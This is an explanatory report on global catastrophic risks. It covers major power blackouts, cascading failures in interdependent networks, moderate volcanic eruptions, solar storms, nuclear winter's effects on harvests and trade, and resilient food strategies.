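Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. In 2012 the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout had caused about 90 deaths in New York City, many more than officials had attributed to it at the time.

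NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report from the North American body that writes grid reliability rules, found that the blackout had much in common with those of 1965 and 1996, including contact with trees and operators who were poorly trained and could not see what was happening on the grid. The industry had known about these problems for decades, but its rules were voluntary. The inquiry's main recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. The US Congress did so in 2005, and the first binding standards, which cover tree trimming and operator training among other things, took effect in 2007. Utilities have also installed many more sensors that take synchronized readings across the grid, so operators can see trouble in neighboring areas.

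### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. This time the voltage was too high rather than too low. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

Voltage, which is a little like water pressure, tends to rise when power lines are lightly loaded. Power plants can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants that were supposed to help control voltage absorbed too little reactive power. Operators had to switch on other voltage-lowering equipment by hand and did not have time to connect all of it.

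About half an hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing the flow to France, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected a group of power plants in the south. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further, which disconnected more plants and raised the voltage again. Within about 20 seconds this positive feedback had helped to remove 2.5 gigawatts of generation, about a tenth of Spain's demand. About 12 seconds later the whole peninsula had lost power.

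Load shedding, which might have prevented the 2003 blackout, started automatically in 2025 but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which can push the voltage even higher.

Portugal had better voltage control than Spain. Morão (2026) points out in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* that Portugal's operator sends renewable plants instructions in real time, and that none of them disconnected in the first stage. Portugal still lost power because it shared a grid with Spain, and the loss of so much Spanish generation caused blackouts in both countries. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected within seconds. A small part of southwestern France had a brief outage, and the rest of Europe was undisturbed.

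Those same lines helped Spain recover. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, so operators must rebuild a dead grid step by step. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, power from France reached the first Spanish substation ten minutes after the collapse. Morocco also supplied power, and some Spanish plants restarted without outside power. Portugal, which is connected only to Spain, began its recovery with two of its own plants and had restored supply about 12 hours after the collapse. Spain had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. the next day.

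Morão estimates that 47 million people lost power, while the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 60 million, which is closer to the area's population. *Remembering the 28th of April*, from the energy policy organization RAP, reports up to eight deaths attributed to the blackout.

### Who could have prevented it, and what has changed?

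In its report, Red Eléctrica blamed a series of events that went far beyond what the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive. UKERC was more critical, saying the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Both can be right, because the N-1 rule covers one failure at a time and gives little protection when many plants share the same weakness and fail for the same reason.

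Morão argues that the deeper failures were institutional. Spain had 24 gigawatts of renewable capacity that could have helped control voltage, but the operator sent these plants their instructions by email and gave them several days to comply. The rules dated from 2000, and a proposal to update them had been awaiting approval for four years.

Spain adopted the new rules after the blackout. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Red Eléctrica had approved 15 of a potential 32.5 gigawatts of capacity to follow voltage instructions in real time. In the meantime, the operator has run more gas plants to keep the grid stable, which costs more.

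Preparations for restarting the grid after another blackout are less advanced. Spain's regulator called the 2025 recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the full restart process and that some power plants in the plan were unavailable on the day (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). In October 2026, the European Commission opened a case against Spain for not publishing an updated blackout plan due in January (RTVE, 2026, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*).

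### A model of two networks that need each other

Both inquiries describe failures within a power grid. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, models what happens when two networks depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications system that controls it. *Nature* published the paper in 2010.

The model has two networks, each made of points, called nodes, with random links between them. Every node has a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. The model begins by removing a random share of the nodes in one network. Their partners fail, which splits the second network into pieces. Nodes in the smaller pieces then fail, and so do their partners in the first network. This continues until no more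 nodes fail.

If *s* is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and *k* is the average number of links per node, the share still working at the end, *W*, satisfies

*W* = *s* × (1 − *e*^(−*kW*))².

The formula for an isolated network is the same except that the bracket isn't squared. With four links per node, an isolated network declines gradually and keeps a large working cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes. Two interdependent networks hold up almost as well at first, and a loss of 10% leaves 84% working. A loss of 38% still leaves 37% working, but a loss of 39% leaves nothing working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats this abrupt collapse as the main difference between interdependent and isolated networks.

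A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the same pattern makes interdependent networks more likely to collapse, because a well-connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another.

In the example above, the initial failure has to destroy more than a third of a network, although the model is often cited as evidence that small failures can bring down modern infrastructure. Sparser networks are much more fragile. A random loss of about 2% is enough to bring down a network with 2.5 links per node. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the model's links represent real ones.

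Real infrastructure differs in several ways from network models in which a node fails when it loses its partner in another network or is cut off from the largest cluster. Electricity flows according to physical laws, so an overload can appear far from the original failure. A well-supplied area may keep working after it is cut off from the largest cluster, as most of New England did in the 2003 blackout. Phone masts have batteries, and many power plants can run for a while without outside communications. Buldyrev and two colleagues later found that if enough nodes can manage without a partner, the collapse is gradual rather than sudden.

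Mert Korkali, Paul Hines and colleagues tested the 2010 model against more realistic simulations in 2017. In all but the most extreme case, connecting a power grid more closely to a communications network made it less vulnerable, because operators could use the information to stop a cascade. This is a serious objection to applying the model directly to power grids. Dependence may still be harmful, though, because the benefit relies on communications surviving long enough to be useful.

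A failure of this kind happened in Texas in February 2021, when severe cold froze gas wells and power plants and left the grid short of power. Utilities cut off customers to save the grid, but they also cut off some of the facilities that supplied gas to power plants, which made the shortage worse. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold. The cutoffs did prevent a complete collapse, which the grid operator said had been less than five minutes away. Texas has since required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather, and utilities now have better information about which gas facilities not to cut off.

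### A moderate eruption and a hundred thousand flights

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over Europe. The eruption rated 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, and eruptions with that rating happen somewhere in the world every year or two. Each step at this end of the scale means about ten times as much material, so Tambora, which rated 7, was roughly a thousand times as large.

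When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, authorities closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, and the rule at the time was to avoid ash altogether. Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights. Kenyan growers threw away flowers and vegetables that they could not fly to Europe, and Nissan stopped some production in Japan because it had run out of a sensor made in Ireland.

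The disruption ended partly because regulators and engine makers agreed on how much ash an engine could tolerate, which allowed flights through air with little ash. When a larger Icelandic eruption followed in May 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 flights. The new rules helped limit the cancellations, as did the wind and the coarser ash, which fell out of the air sooner.

Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argue in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* that moderate eruptions deserve more attention. In their view, researchers have concentrated on colossal eruptions because they assumed that global damage grows with eruption size. That assumption is weaker now that shipping routes, undersea cables, factories and air routes cluster in a few places, some of them close to volcanoes. A moderate eruption near one of these clusters might do more worldwide harm than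 a much larger eruption elsewhere.

They compared where important systems cluster with where volcanoes can produce eruptions of VEI 3 to 6. They identified seven overlaps, which they call pinch points, and described how an eruption near each might interrupt trade, transport or communications. A later abstract, *Lower magnitude volcanic eruptions as Global Catastrophic Risk* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2022), describes pinch points as places where people have put efficiency before resilience, and uses Eyjafjallajökull as its example.

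The comparison shows that the world is exposed, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Mani and colleagues give no probability that an eruption would disable a pinch point and do not model how many people would die. Their paper, *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, also defines global catastrophic risks broadly, as events that might damage human welfare on a global scale. A severe recession could do that without killing anywhere near 10% of humanity.

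The Eyjafjallajökull eruption supports the claim that a moderate eruption can disrupt supply chains on other continents. It is poor evidence that such a disruption could lead to global catastrophe, because the losses came to a few billion dollars and ended soon after flights resumed. Ships can usually take a longer route, and cable companies can reroute data while they make repairs. A disruption to trade would be far more dangerous if it cut off food or fertilizer for a long time.

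The paper is more useful for deciding what to protect. Its argument supports keeping more stock, spreading out suppliers and cables, and monitoring moderate volcanoes near important infrastructure. These measures would also help after an earthquake or a shipping accident, so they may be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe is small.

### How long would a solar storm leave people without power?

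A solar storm can affect several continents at once, unlike a volcano, which damages what is near it. The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetized gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long conductors such as power lines. These currents can destabilize the grid's voltage and overheat transformers, the machines that raise or lower voltage.

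The strongest well-documented geomagnetic storm came in September 1859, before there were power grids. People saw auroras in the tropics. Telegraph equipment gave operators shocks and set paper on fire. Some operators disconnected their batteries and sent messages using only the current from the storm.

A weaker storm in March 1989 caused the most serious blackout of this kind. Currents from the storm disrupted equipment that controlled voltage in Quebec, and protective devices switched that equipment off. The grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, leaving six million people without power, most of them for about nine hours. The utility, Hydro-Québec, has since changed these devices' settings and installed equipment on many of its lines to block the currents.

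Experts disagree about what a geomagnetic storm like the one in 1859 would do today. In 2008 a workshop report from the US National Academies publicized an analysis in which a very severe storm put more than 300 large American transformers at risk and left 130 million people without power, with full recovery possibly taking four to ten years. In 2012 NERC concluded that the most likely result was a voltage collapse like Quebec's, which operators could reverse in hours or days. A 2013 report by the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of outages lasting from 16 days to two years.

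Most of the disagreement is about how many transformers a severe geomagnetic storm would destroy. Manufacturers build large ones to order, and buyers have recently waited two years or more. If hundreds failed together, there would be too few spares. But a transformer takes time to overheat, and a grid that collapses quickly may disconnect it first. The 1989 storm destroyed very few. In May 2024 the strongest storm in two decades caused no major blackout, though it disrupted the satellite navigation that many farmers use for planting.

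The shorter estimates fit this experience better. But no modern grid has faced a storm as strong as the one in 1859, so the record can't rule out damage that would take months or years to repair in some regions. It is also unclear how often such storms occur. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of one at about 12% per decade, while David Moriña and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it was between 0.5% and 1.9%.

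Grid operators would have some warning. A cloud usually takes between 15 hours and several days to reach the Earth, and spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometers away can measure it 15 to 60 minutes before it arrives. Operators can use this time to cancel maintenance, reduce flows on heavily loaded lines and bring reserves online. US rules require grid companies to study how a once-in-a-century storm would affect their equipment and to fix serious weaknesses. Some companies also share spare transformers.

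### Why has every cascade stopped?

UKERC notes that the world has one or two major power outages in an average year. Operators have ended all of them, usually within days. This record is encouraging, but by itself it is weak evidence that an unstoppable cascade is very unlikely. Sixty years without one would still be compatible with a yearly chance of about 1 in 180, by the formula Baum uses for events that have never happened.

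The physical limits on blackouts are better evidence that they won't spread worldwide. There is no worldwide grid, and North America alone has several grids, joined by links that transfer power without synchronizing their frequencies. A cascade of overloads therefore stops when it has no more connected grid to spread through, as happened in 2003 and 2025. Most equipment also shuts down before it is damaged, so operators can usually restart the grid after a blackout.

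The largest blackout on record affected northern and eastern India in July 2012. More than 600 million people, almost 9% of humanity, lived in the area, although many of them already had no electricity. Operators restored most of the supply within a day, and few people died. The death toll of a blackout depends much more on how long it lasts than on how many people lose power, because hospitals, water pumps and cold stores can often run on backup power for a day or two.

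The best evidence on long outages comes from Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria wrecked its grid in September 2017, and it took about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. A government-commissioned study estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, about 0.09% of the population. The storm's other damage contributed, so the outage alone caused fewer. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food, generators and thousands of repair workers from elsewhere.

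The main reason for caution about larger cascades is that recovery has depended on this outside help. Spain restarted with power from France and Morocco, and Puerto Rico relied on the mainland. If every region lost power at once, nobody would have electricity or repair crews to spare. A cascade spreading from one place is unlikely to cause this, but a severe solar storm or flaws in widely used software could cause failures in many places at once. AI models are now good at finding such flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world and grounded thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update in just over an hour, but some customers took days to recover.

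The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 had small, unintentional triggers. Blackouts caused deliberately by hackers have been much smaller. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The hackers had spent months preparing, but the power companies restored supply within six hours by sending workers to switch the equipment back on by hand.

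## What would a sudden loss of sunlight do to food supplies?

A long loss of sunlight would reduce food production, whereas infrastructure failures mostly interrupt the delivery of food that already exists. Researchers use the term "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" for a sudden dimming over much of the Earth that lasts for years, caused by a huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid or comet impact, or a nuclear war that sets cities on fire. Most of the detailed modeling is about nuclear war, so researchers often apply its results to eruptions and impacts.

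### How soot could stay in the air for years

Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so an ordinary fire cannot dim the Sun for long. A very intense fire can send smoke much higher because its heat drives air upward, and water vapor in the rising air condenses and releases more heat. The extreme case is a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air from all sides into a single column of smoke.

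Soot can then keep rising without the fire. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot with it. Smoke that a fire has lifted only to the top of the lower atmosphere can enter the stratosphere this way. Rain cannot remove it there, and the continued heating counteracts its slow fall.

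Satellites recorded this process after the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020. Between January and March 2020, smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometers, and some reached 35. Only about 2.5% of the smoke was soot, and the rest was other carbon compounds, which absorb less light.

Volcanic sulfate droplets mostly reflect sunlight, so they warm the surrounding air much less than soot does. As a result, they do not lift themselves as soot does and tend to fall out sooner. In the energy balance used for Tambora, the sulfate veil thinned by two thirds a year and the cooling peaked at just over 0.4°C. If the veil had thinned by a fifth a year, a plausible round number for soot, the cooling would have reached 1.2°C.

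Soot also heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. In some simulations of a regional war, parts of the stratosphere warm by as much as 80°C. Crops that survived the cold might then face more ultraviolet light as the soot cleared.

### Six scenarios, from 5 to 150 teragrams

In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how soot in the stratosphere would affect the world's food supply. They started with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The Australian fires put at most about 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, so the smallest scenario has at least about 250 times as much.

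A climate model calculated the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight for each scenario. Xia and colleagues fed these into a model of ocean fishing and a crop model that simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They then worked out how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food.

At 5 Tg, the average temperature over the world's cropland falls by up to 1.5°C, and the four crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That is a larger drop than any since worldwide records began in 1961. At 47 Tg, the loss reaches about 50%. At 150 Tg, cropland cools by up to 14.8°C and loses about three quarters of its sunlight, and crop production falls by around 90% in the third and fourth years.

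Cold causes much of the damage. Plants grow more slowly, and where summers are short they may not mature before autumn. The losses are therefore greatest in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where crop production falls by more than half even at 27 Tg. Fish catches fall less than crop production, but the sea supplies too few calories to make up the difference.

The table gives Xia and colleagues' results for a world in which international food trade has stopped and people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock. The last column shows the number of people without food as a share of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used data from 2010.

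| Soot | Change in the world's food supply, year 2 | People without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | +14% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | −6% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | −17% | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | −28% | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | −37% | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | −77% | 5.3 billion | 80% |

On these figures, hunger alone would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe somewhere between 5 and 16 Tg.

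### What the famine figures assume

In the first row of the table, eating animal feed gives people 14% more food worldwide than in 2010. Yet 255 million have none, because trade has stopped and many countries cannot feed themselves. Xia and colleagues calculate that ending trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of the population, or about 350 million people, without enough food even in normal sunlight. The death toll at 5 Tg therefore depends mainly on the assumption about trade.

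If countries shared all food equally, there would be enough for everyone at 5 Tg without any other change. At 47 Tg, people would also have to waste nothing at home and eat all the crops now grown for animals. At 150 Tg, sharing would not be enough. Equal sharing is also unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world grew more than enough for everybody.

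Other assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. Xia and colleagues assume that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or move to warmer land, and they leave out foods that need little sunlight, which the next section covers. They also leave out killing frosts, ultraviolet damage and shortages of fuel and fertilizer. Within each country, they assume that some people get just enough food to live on and the rest get none. This rule produces the fewest deaths for a given amount of food, but any government would find it hard to carry out.

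Other crop models give broadly similar losses. In 2020, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran six of them for the 5 Tg scenario, and production fell by 13% for maize, 11% for wheat, 3% for rice and 17% for soybeans. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) used a different model for maize, covering 38,572 locations according to PreventionWeb. It assumed that farmers could choose faster-maturing varieties as the weather got colder. Annual production still fell by 7% at 5 Tg and 80% at 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. Ultraviolet damage peaked six to eight years after the war, when the cold was already easing.

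### The dispute over how much soot would rise

All of these estimates start with soot that is already high in the atmosphere. Scientists disagree much more about how much would get there.

Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Owen Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues have argued since 2007 that even a regional war could cool the whole planet. Robock and Toon also co-wrote the 2022 food study. In its early work on a regional war, the group estimated how much soot the fires would produce, assumed that rain would remove a fifth of it as it rose, and put the remaining 5 Tg into a climate model.

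In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modeled the fire and its smoke directly instead. For a similar war, they found that well under 1 Tg of soot would reach the stratosphere and that the effect on climate would be minimal. Robock, Toon and colleagues replied that the modeled district contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped too soon. The Los Alamos team then tried a case with much more fuel. They reported that it produced a firestorm, but that still not much soot reached the stratosphere.

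The Los Alamos model also left out the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses. In 2020 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that leaving out this heat lowered the height at which most of the soot collected in one simulation from 15 kilometers to about 8. They also found that weaker fires had a negligible effect on climate but that intense ones could have a serious effect. They took the total amount of soot from Robock and Toon's group, so their work is independent evidence about how high soot would rise but not about how much the fires would produce.

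The wartime fires in Hamburg, Hiroshima and Nagasaki do not settle the matter, because nobody measured how much soot they put into the stratosphere. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 sent smoke up to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers, near the bottom of the stratosphere. Hiroshima also burned in a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much ground as Hiroshima's.

The Australian wildfires are the best-measured recent case. The National Academies combined several satellite studies and estimated that 28% of the smoke reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. If city fires sent up no larger a share of their smoke, Robock and Toon's 5 Tg would fall to less than 2 Tg. But the Australian fires were spread over a huge area and many never produced a tall plume, so a single intense fire might send up a larger share. Some simulations also treat smoke as pure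 soot, which rises very quickly, while real smoke contains other compounds that absorb less sunlight. Smoke from buildings may be blacker than smoke from trees, but nobody knows by how much.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the argument back to the 1980s, when Carl Sagan and others predicted freezing temperatures in summer and the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore called Sagan a "propagandizer". Later studies that decade predicted less extreme cooling but still a catastrophe. Ross points out that university scientists have generally found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in a strong nuclear posture, have generally played them down. This pattern is a good reason to want independent checks, but it is not evidence about soot, and Livermore's results for intense fires do not fit it well.

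### What the National Academies concluded

The 2025 review included no modeling of its own and did not say which group was right. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how wars would unfold, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The National Academies also stress that uncertainty grows with each step. If three steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, for instance, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of eight.

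The committee found that many older studies had assumed far larger arsenals than countries have today, and that some had assumed countries would use every weapon. It considered it more realistic that they would use about half. The 150 Tg scenario, which is not from those studies, still involves more than twice as many weapons as the committee's largest scenario. The committee adds that the number used in a real war could be considerably higher or lower.

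The National Academies recommend that separate teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027, the UN's first on the subject since 1988.

The case that 50 or 100 Tg of soot in the stratosphere would ruin harvests is therefore much stronger than the case that any particular war would put it there. The argument about burning cities does not apply in the same way to a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, but the harvest models are still relevant.

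### Growing crops in a simulated nuclear winter

Researchers developed those harvest models for normal conditions, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of this research, notes that nobody had calibrated them to the dim light of a nuclear winter.

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiment to test this with staple crops. They grew wheat, canola and potatoes in growth chambers, which are enclosed spaces with controlled light and temperature. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* describes two sets of conditions, representing a tropical and a temperate site in an extreme nuclear winter. The tropical conditions were 18 to 20°C, with light about a tenth as strong as midday sunshine on a clear day.

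All three crops produced viable yields in the tropical chamber. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. In a field, fallen wheat is hard to harvest and often rots.

The experiment's results broadly match those of the crop models, which also predict that warmer regions would keep more of their harvest. But the models do not include collapsing stems, so they may overestimate wheat harvests in cooler places. Including stem collapse would hardly change the worldwide total at 150 Tg, since the models already predict that most temperate harvests would fail. It could matter much more in milder scenarios, which the experiment did not simulate.

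The tropical result is encouraging, but the chambers reproduced only light and temperature. Farmers in a real nuclear winter might also face weaker monsoon rains and have little fertilizer. They would need the right seed as well, and many tropical farmers grow neither wheat nor canola.

### Why lost sunlight would disrupt trade

Xia and colleagues assumed that food trade would stop completely, while other researchers have assumed it would continue as it does now. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examines what might happen in between. It compares the 37 Tg scenario with a worldwide loss of infrastructure, for example after an extreme solar storm or pandemic, in which farmers run out of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. Both catastrophes reduce wheat yields by a similar amount in the median country.

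The model is a network of countries linked by how much wheat, maize, rice and soybeans they sold one another in 2022. If a country's yield falls by 30%, the model reduces each of its exports by 30%. Countries in the model do not find new suppliers.

After a sudden loss of sunlight, some countries would lose all their wheat imports, and Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. By comparison, most countries would lose 20 to 30% of their wheat imports after the loss of infrastructure. Nearly all countries in the Northern Hemisphere would lose most or all of their imported maize if sunlight were lost. Rice imports would fall less, typically by 30 to 50%, because India, the largest exporter, would stay relatively warm.

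The two catastrophes differ because of where the harvests fail. Suppose ten countries grow equal amounts of wheat and only two export it. If every harvest falls by 30%, exports fall by 30%. If three harvests fail completely, including those of both exporters, the world still loses 30% of its wheat, but none is left to trade. A fertilizer shortage resembles the first case because it affects farms almost everywhere. A loss of sunlight is closer to the second because it is worst in the cool northern countries that export much of the world's grain.

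A sudden loss of sunlight would also change which countries trade with each other. Jehn and colleagues sorted countries into trading communities, which are groups that trade mostly among themselves. Most of the wheat communities survived a loss of infrastructure, but nearly half of all countries had different trading partners after a loss of sunlight. Ports, ships and contracts are set up for existing partners, so switching would be slow and expensive.

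More soot makes the disruption worse. At 5 Tg, some countries lose half of their maize imports, and at 150 Tg, trade in all four crops almost stops. Removing the warring countries from the trade network changes little, because the cold has already caused most of the disruption. If a war also destroyed infrastructure worldwide, many countries would lose 70 to 100% of their imports.

### What the trade model leaves out

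The model leaves out export bans, but many countries would probably impose them. Consider, for example, a country that normally harvests 100 tons of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest fell to 70 tons, it would still export 14 in the model, leaving 56 for people who normally eat 80. Few governments would allow that. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports, and the world price roughly tripled within months even though harvests were good.

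Jehn and colleagues therefore regard their results as the minimum disruption to expect from falling yields, unless countries replace the lost food in other ways. This is reasonable where export bans are concerned, but the model may be too pessimistic in another respect, because countries could look for new suppliers, as many did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This would help a few rich importers more than the world as a whole, since it would not create any more grain.

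Estimates of wheat losses are also uncertain because the crop model simulates only spring wheat, while many farmers sow winter wheat in autumn. Jehn and colleagues think the model may overestimate the losses, because winter wheat tolerates cold better and farmers could switch to it. Xia and colleagues think it may underestimate losses of winter wheat, which would grow in even colder weather.

The model's most important omission is transport. A worldwide loss of infrastructure would leave ships without fuel and ports without electricity, but the model counts only the smaller harvests. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that such a loss could be worse than the loss of sunlight once transport is included. Because their finding that lost sunlight is more disruptive is about harvests, it does not show which catastrophe would leave more people hungry.

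### How likely is a global food failure this century?

Jehn and colleagues estimate a more than 90% chance that some event will reduce the world's harvests by at least 10% this century. Most of this figure comes from a 2015 estimate by Mike Rivington and colleagues, and little of it from nuclear war or volcanoes. Rivington's team gave an 80% chance of a loss that large from multiple breadbasket failure, meaning bad harvests in several major farming regions at once.

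An 80% chance per century is about 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 60 years without such a loss would be 38%. The world has had no drop of even 7% since 1961, which is compatible with the estimate but does not confirm it.

To get from 80% to 90%, Jehn and colleagues added the chances of nuclear war and other catastrophes. If these are independent of bad weather, their combined chance must be at least 50% to halve the remaining 20%. This high figure rests on models and judgment, including a 2013 model of how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, earlier estimates by Jehn's coauthor David Denkenberger, and a forecasting tournament. Jehn and colleagues call the numbers highly uncertain.

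A 10% loss would also be far smaller than the losses in the worst scenarios. It would raise prices and could cause severe hunger in poor countries that import food, but grain stocks and animal feed could cover much of the gap for a year. The 90% figure refers to this kind of shock, not to the chance of a famine that kills a tenth of humanity.

The forecasting tournament is more relevant to a famine on that scale. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting about several global risks, and published the results in 2023. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 4%. These figures include deaths from the explosions as well as from hunger. The participants also knew no more than anyone else about how much soot would rise.

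## Could the world be fed through years of reduced sunlight?

The famine estimates in the previous section assume that farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places. In 2014 the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book about what people could eat if they changed how they produced food. Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) in 2017 to continue this research.

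The field studies resilient foods, which people could keep producing, or produce more of, when ordinary farming fails. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for these foods in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review that updates the 2014 book. A resilient food has to feed a large share of the world, stay in production when resources are scarce, and become available before stored food runs out.

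### Stretching the food that already exists

Stored food is the only source that is ready on the first day. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, estimate that in May the world's governments and companies hold enough to feed everyone 2,100 calories a day for 12 months. García Martínez and colleagues use the 2014 book's figure of about six months. Even if the higher estimate is right, the stores would last less than five months at the present rate of use, because crops are also used for animal feed and biofuel. The stores are also unevenly distributed, with about half of the world's stored wheat in China.

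In a normal year, the world's crops contain about 2.6 times the minimum calories people need. Rivers and colleagues estimate that animals eat almost as much human-edible food each year as humanity needs, and that biofuels use another five months' worth. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed to produce 1 calorie of food, and cattle need more than 30.

Reducing the number of animals would take time because slaughterhouses run close to capacity. Rivers and colleagues assume that they could speed up by only about 10%, so the quickest way to save grain is to stop breeding animals that eat it. Dairy cows are worth keeping if they can live on grass and straw, which people can't digest. A kilogram of such feed yields about 400 calories as milk but only 22 as beef. Milk from these cows might meet 8.5% of the world's calorie needs, though nobody knows how well modern Holsteins, bred to eat grain,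 would cope with years of poor straw.

Biofuels would be easier to stop. In 2022 the United States turned enough maize into ethanol to feed about 600 million people. Many countries require fuel companies to use a fixed amount of biofuel even after a bad harvest. García Martínez and colleagues suggest relaxing these rules automatically when food prices are very high, which would create a "virtual stock" of grain at little cost in normal years. At 150 Tg of soot, the most extreme scenario in the previous section, Argentina could not feed its own people if it kept its present meat and biofuel industries, but it could feed almost four times its population if the crops they use went to people instead.

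People could also waste less food. Rivers and colleagues expect waste after harvest to fall from 24–29% of production to 6–10% if food prices triple, but many people would be unable to buy enough food at those prices.

These changes have some precedent. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands moved from livestock to staple crops, and rationing improved the diets of Britain's poorest people. But Britain was still importing food from countries with normal harvests.

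### Moving hardier crops to warmer places

Potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet tolerate cold better than maize or rice, so farmers in the tropics could grow them if northern fields froze. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulated six major crops and found that the best choice depends on how cold it gets. With 16 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, farmers would do best to plant more rice and maize, which produce many calories. With 150 Tg, they would need to switch large areas to hardier crops such as rapeseed, which could raise food production in the worst year from about 15% of normal to about 30%.

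In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, the growth-chamber experiment described in the previous section, wheat in the tropical chamber yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tons per hectare, about 60% of the present world average. That range includes three of the six pots that had too little water, so drought did not ruin the crop. This is encouraging for places without irrigation, but six pots are a very small test. The canola (a type of rapeseed) and potato results come from single pots. Unlike the wheat, canola stayed upright in the temperate chamber.

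Seed could be a bigger problem than climate. In their global estimate, Rivers and colleagues assume that potatoes expand from 1.7% of the world's food cropland to 14%. Potatoes are grown by planting other potatoes, usually about two tons per hectare, so planting all the extra land at once would take most of a normal year's world harvest. Growers would probably have to spend at least one season growing more seed potatoes first. Rivers and colleagues allow ten months before relocated crops improve harvests, which seems optimistic for potatoes on this scale.

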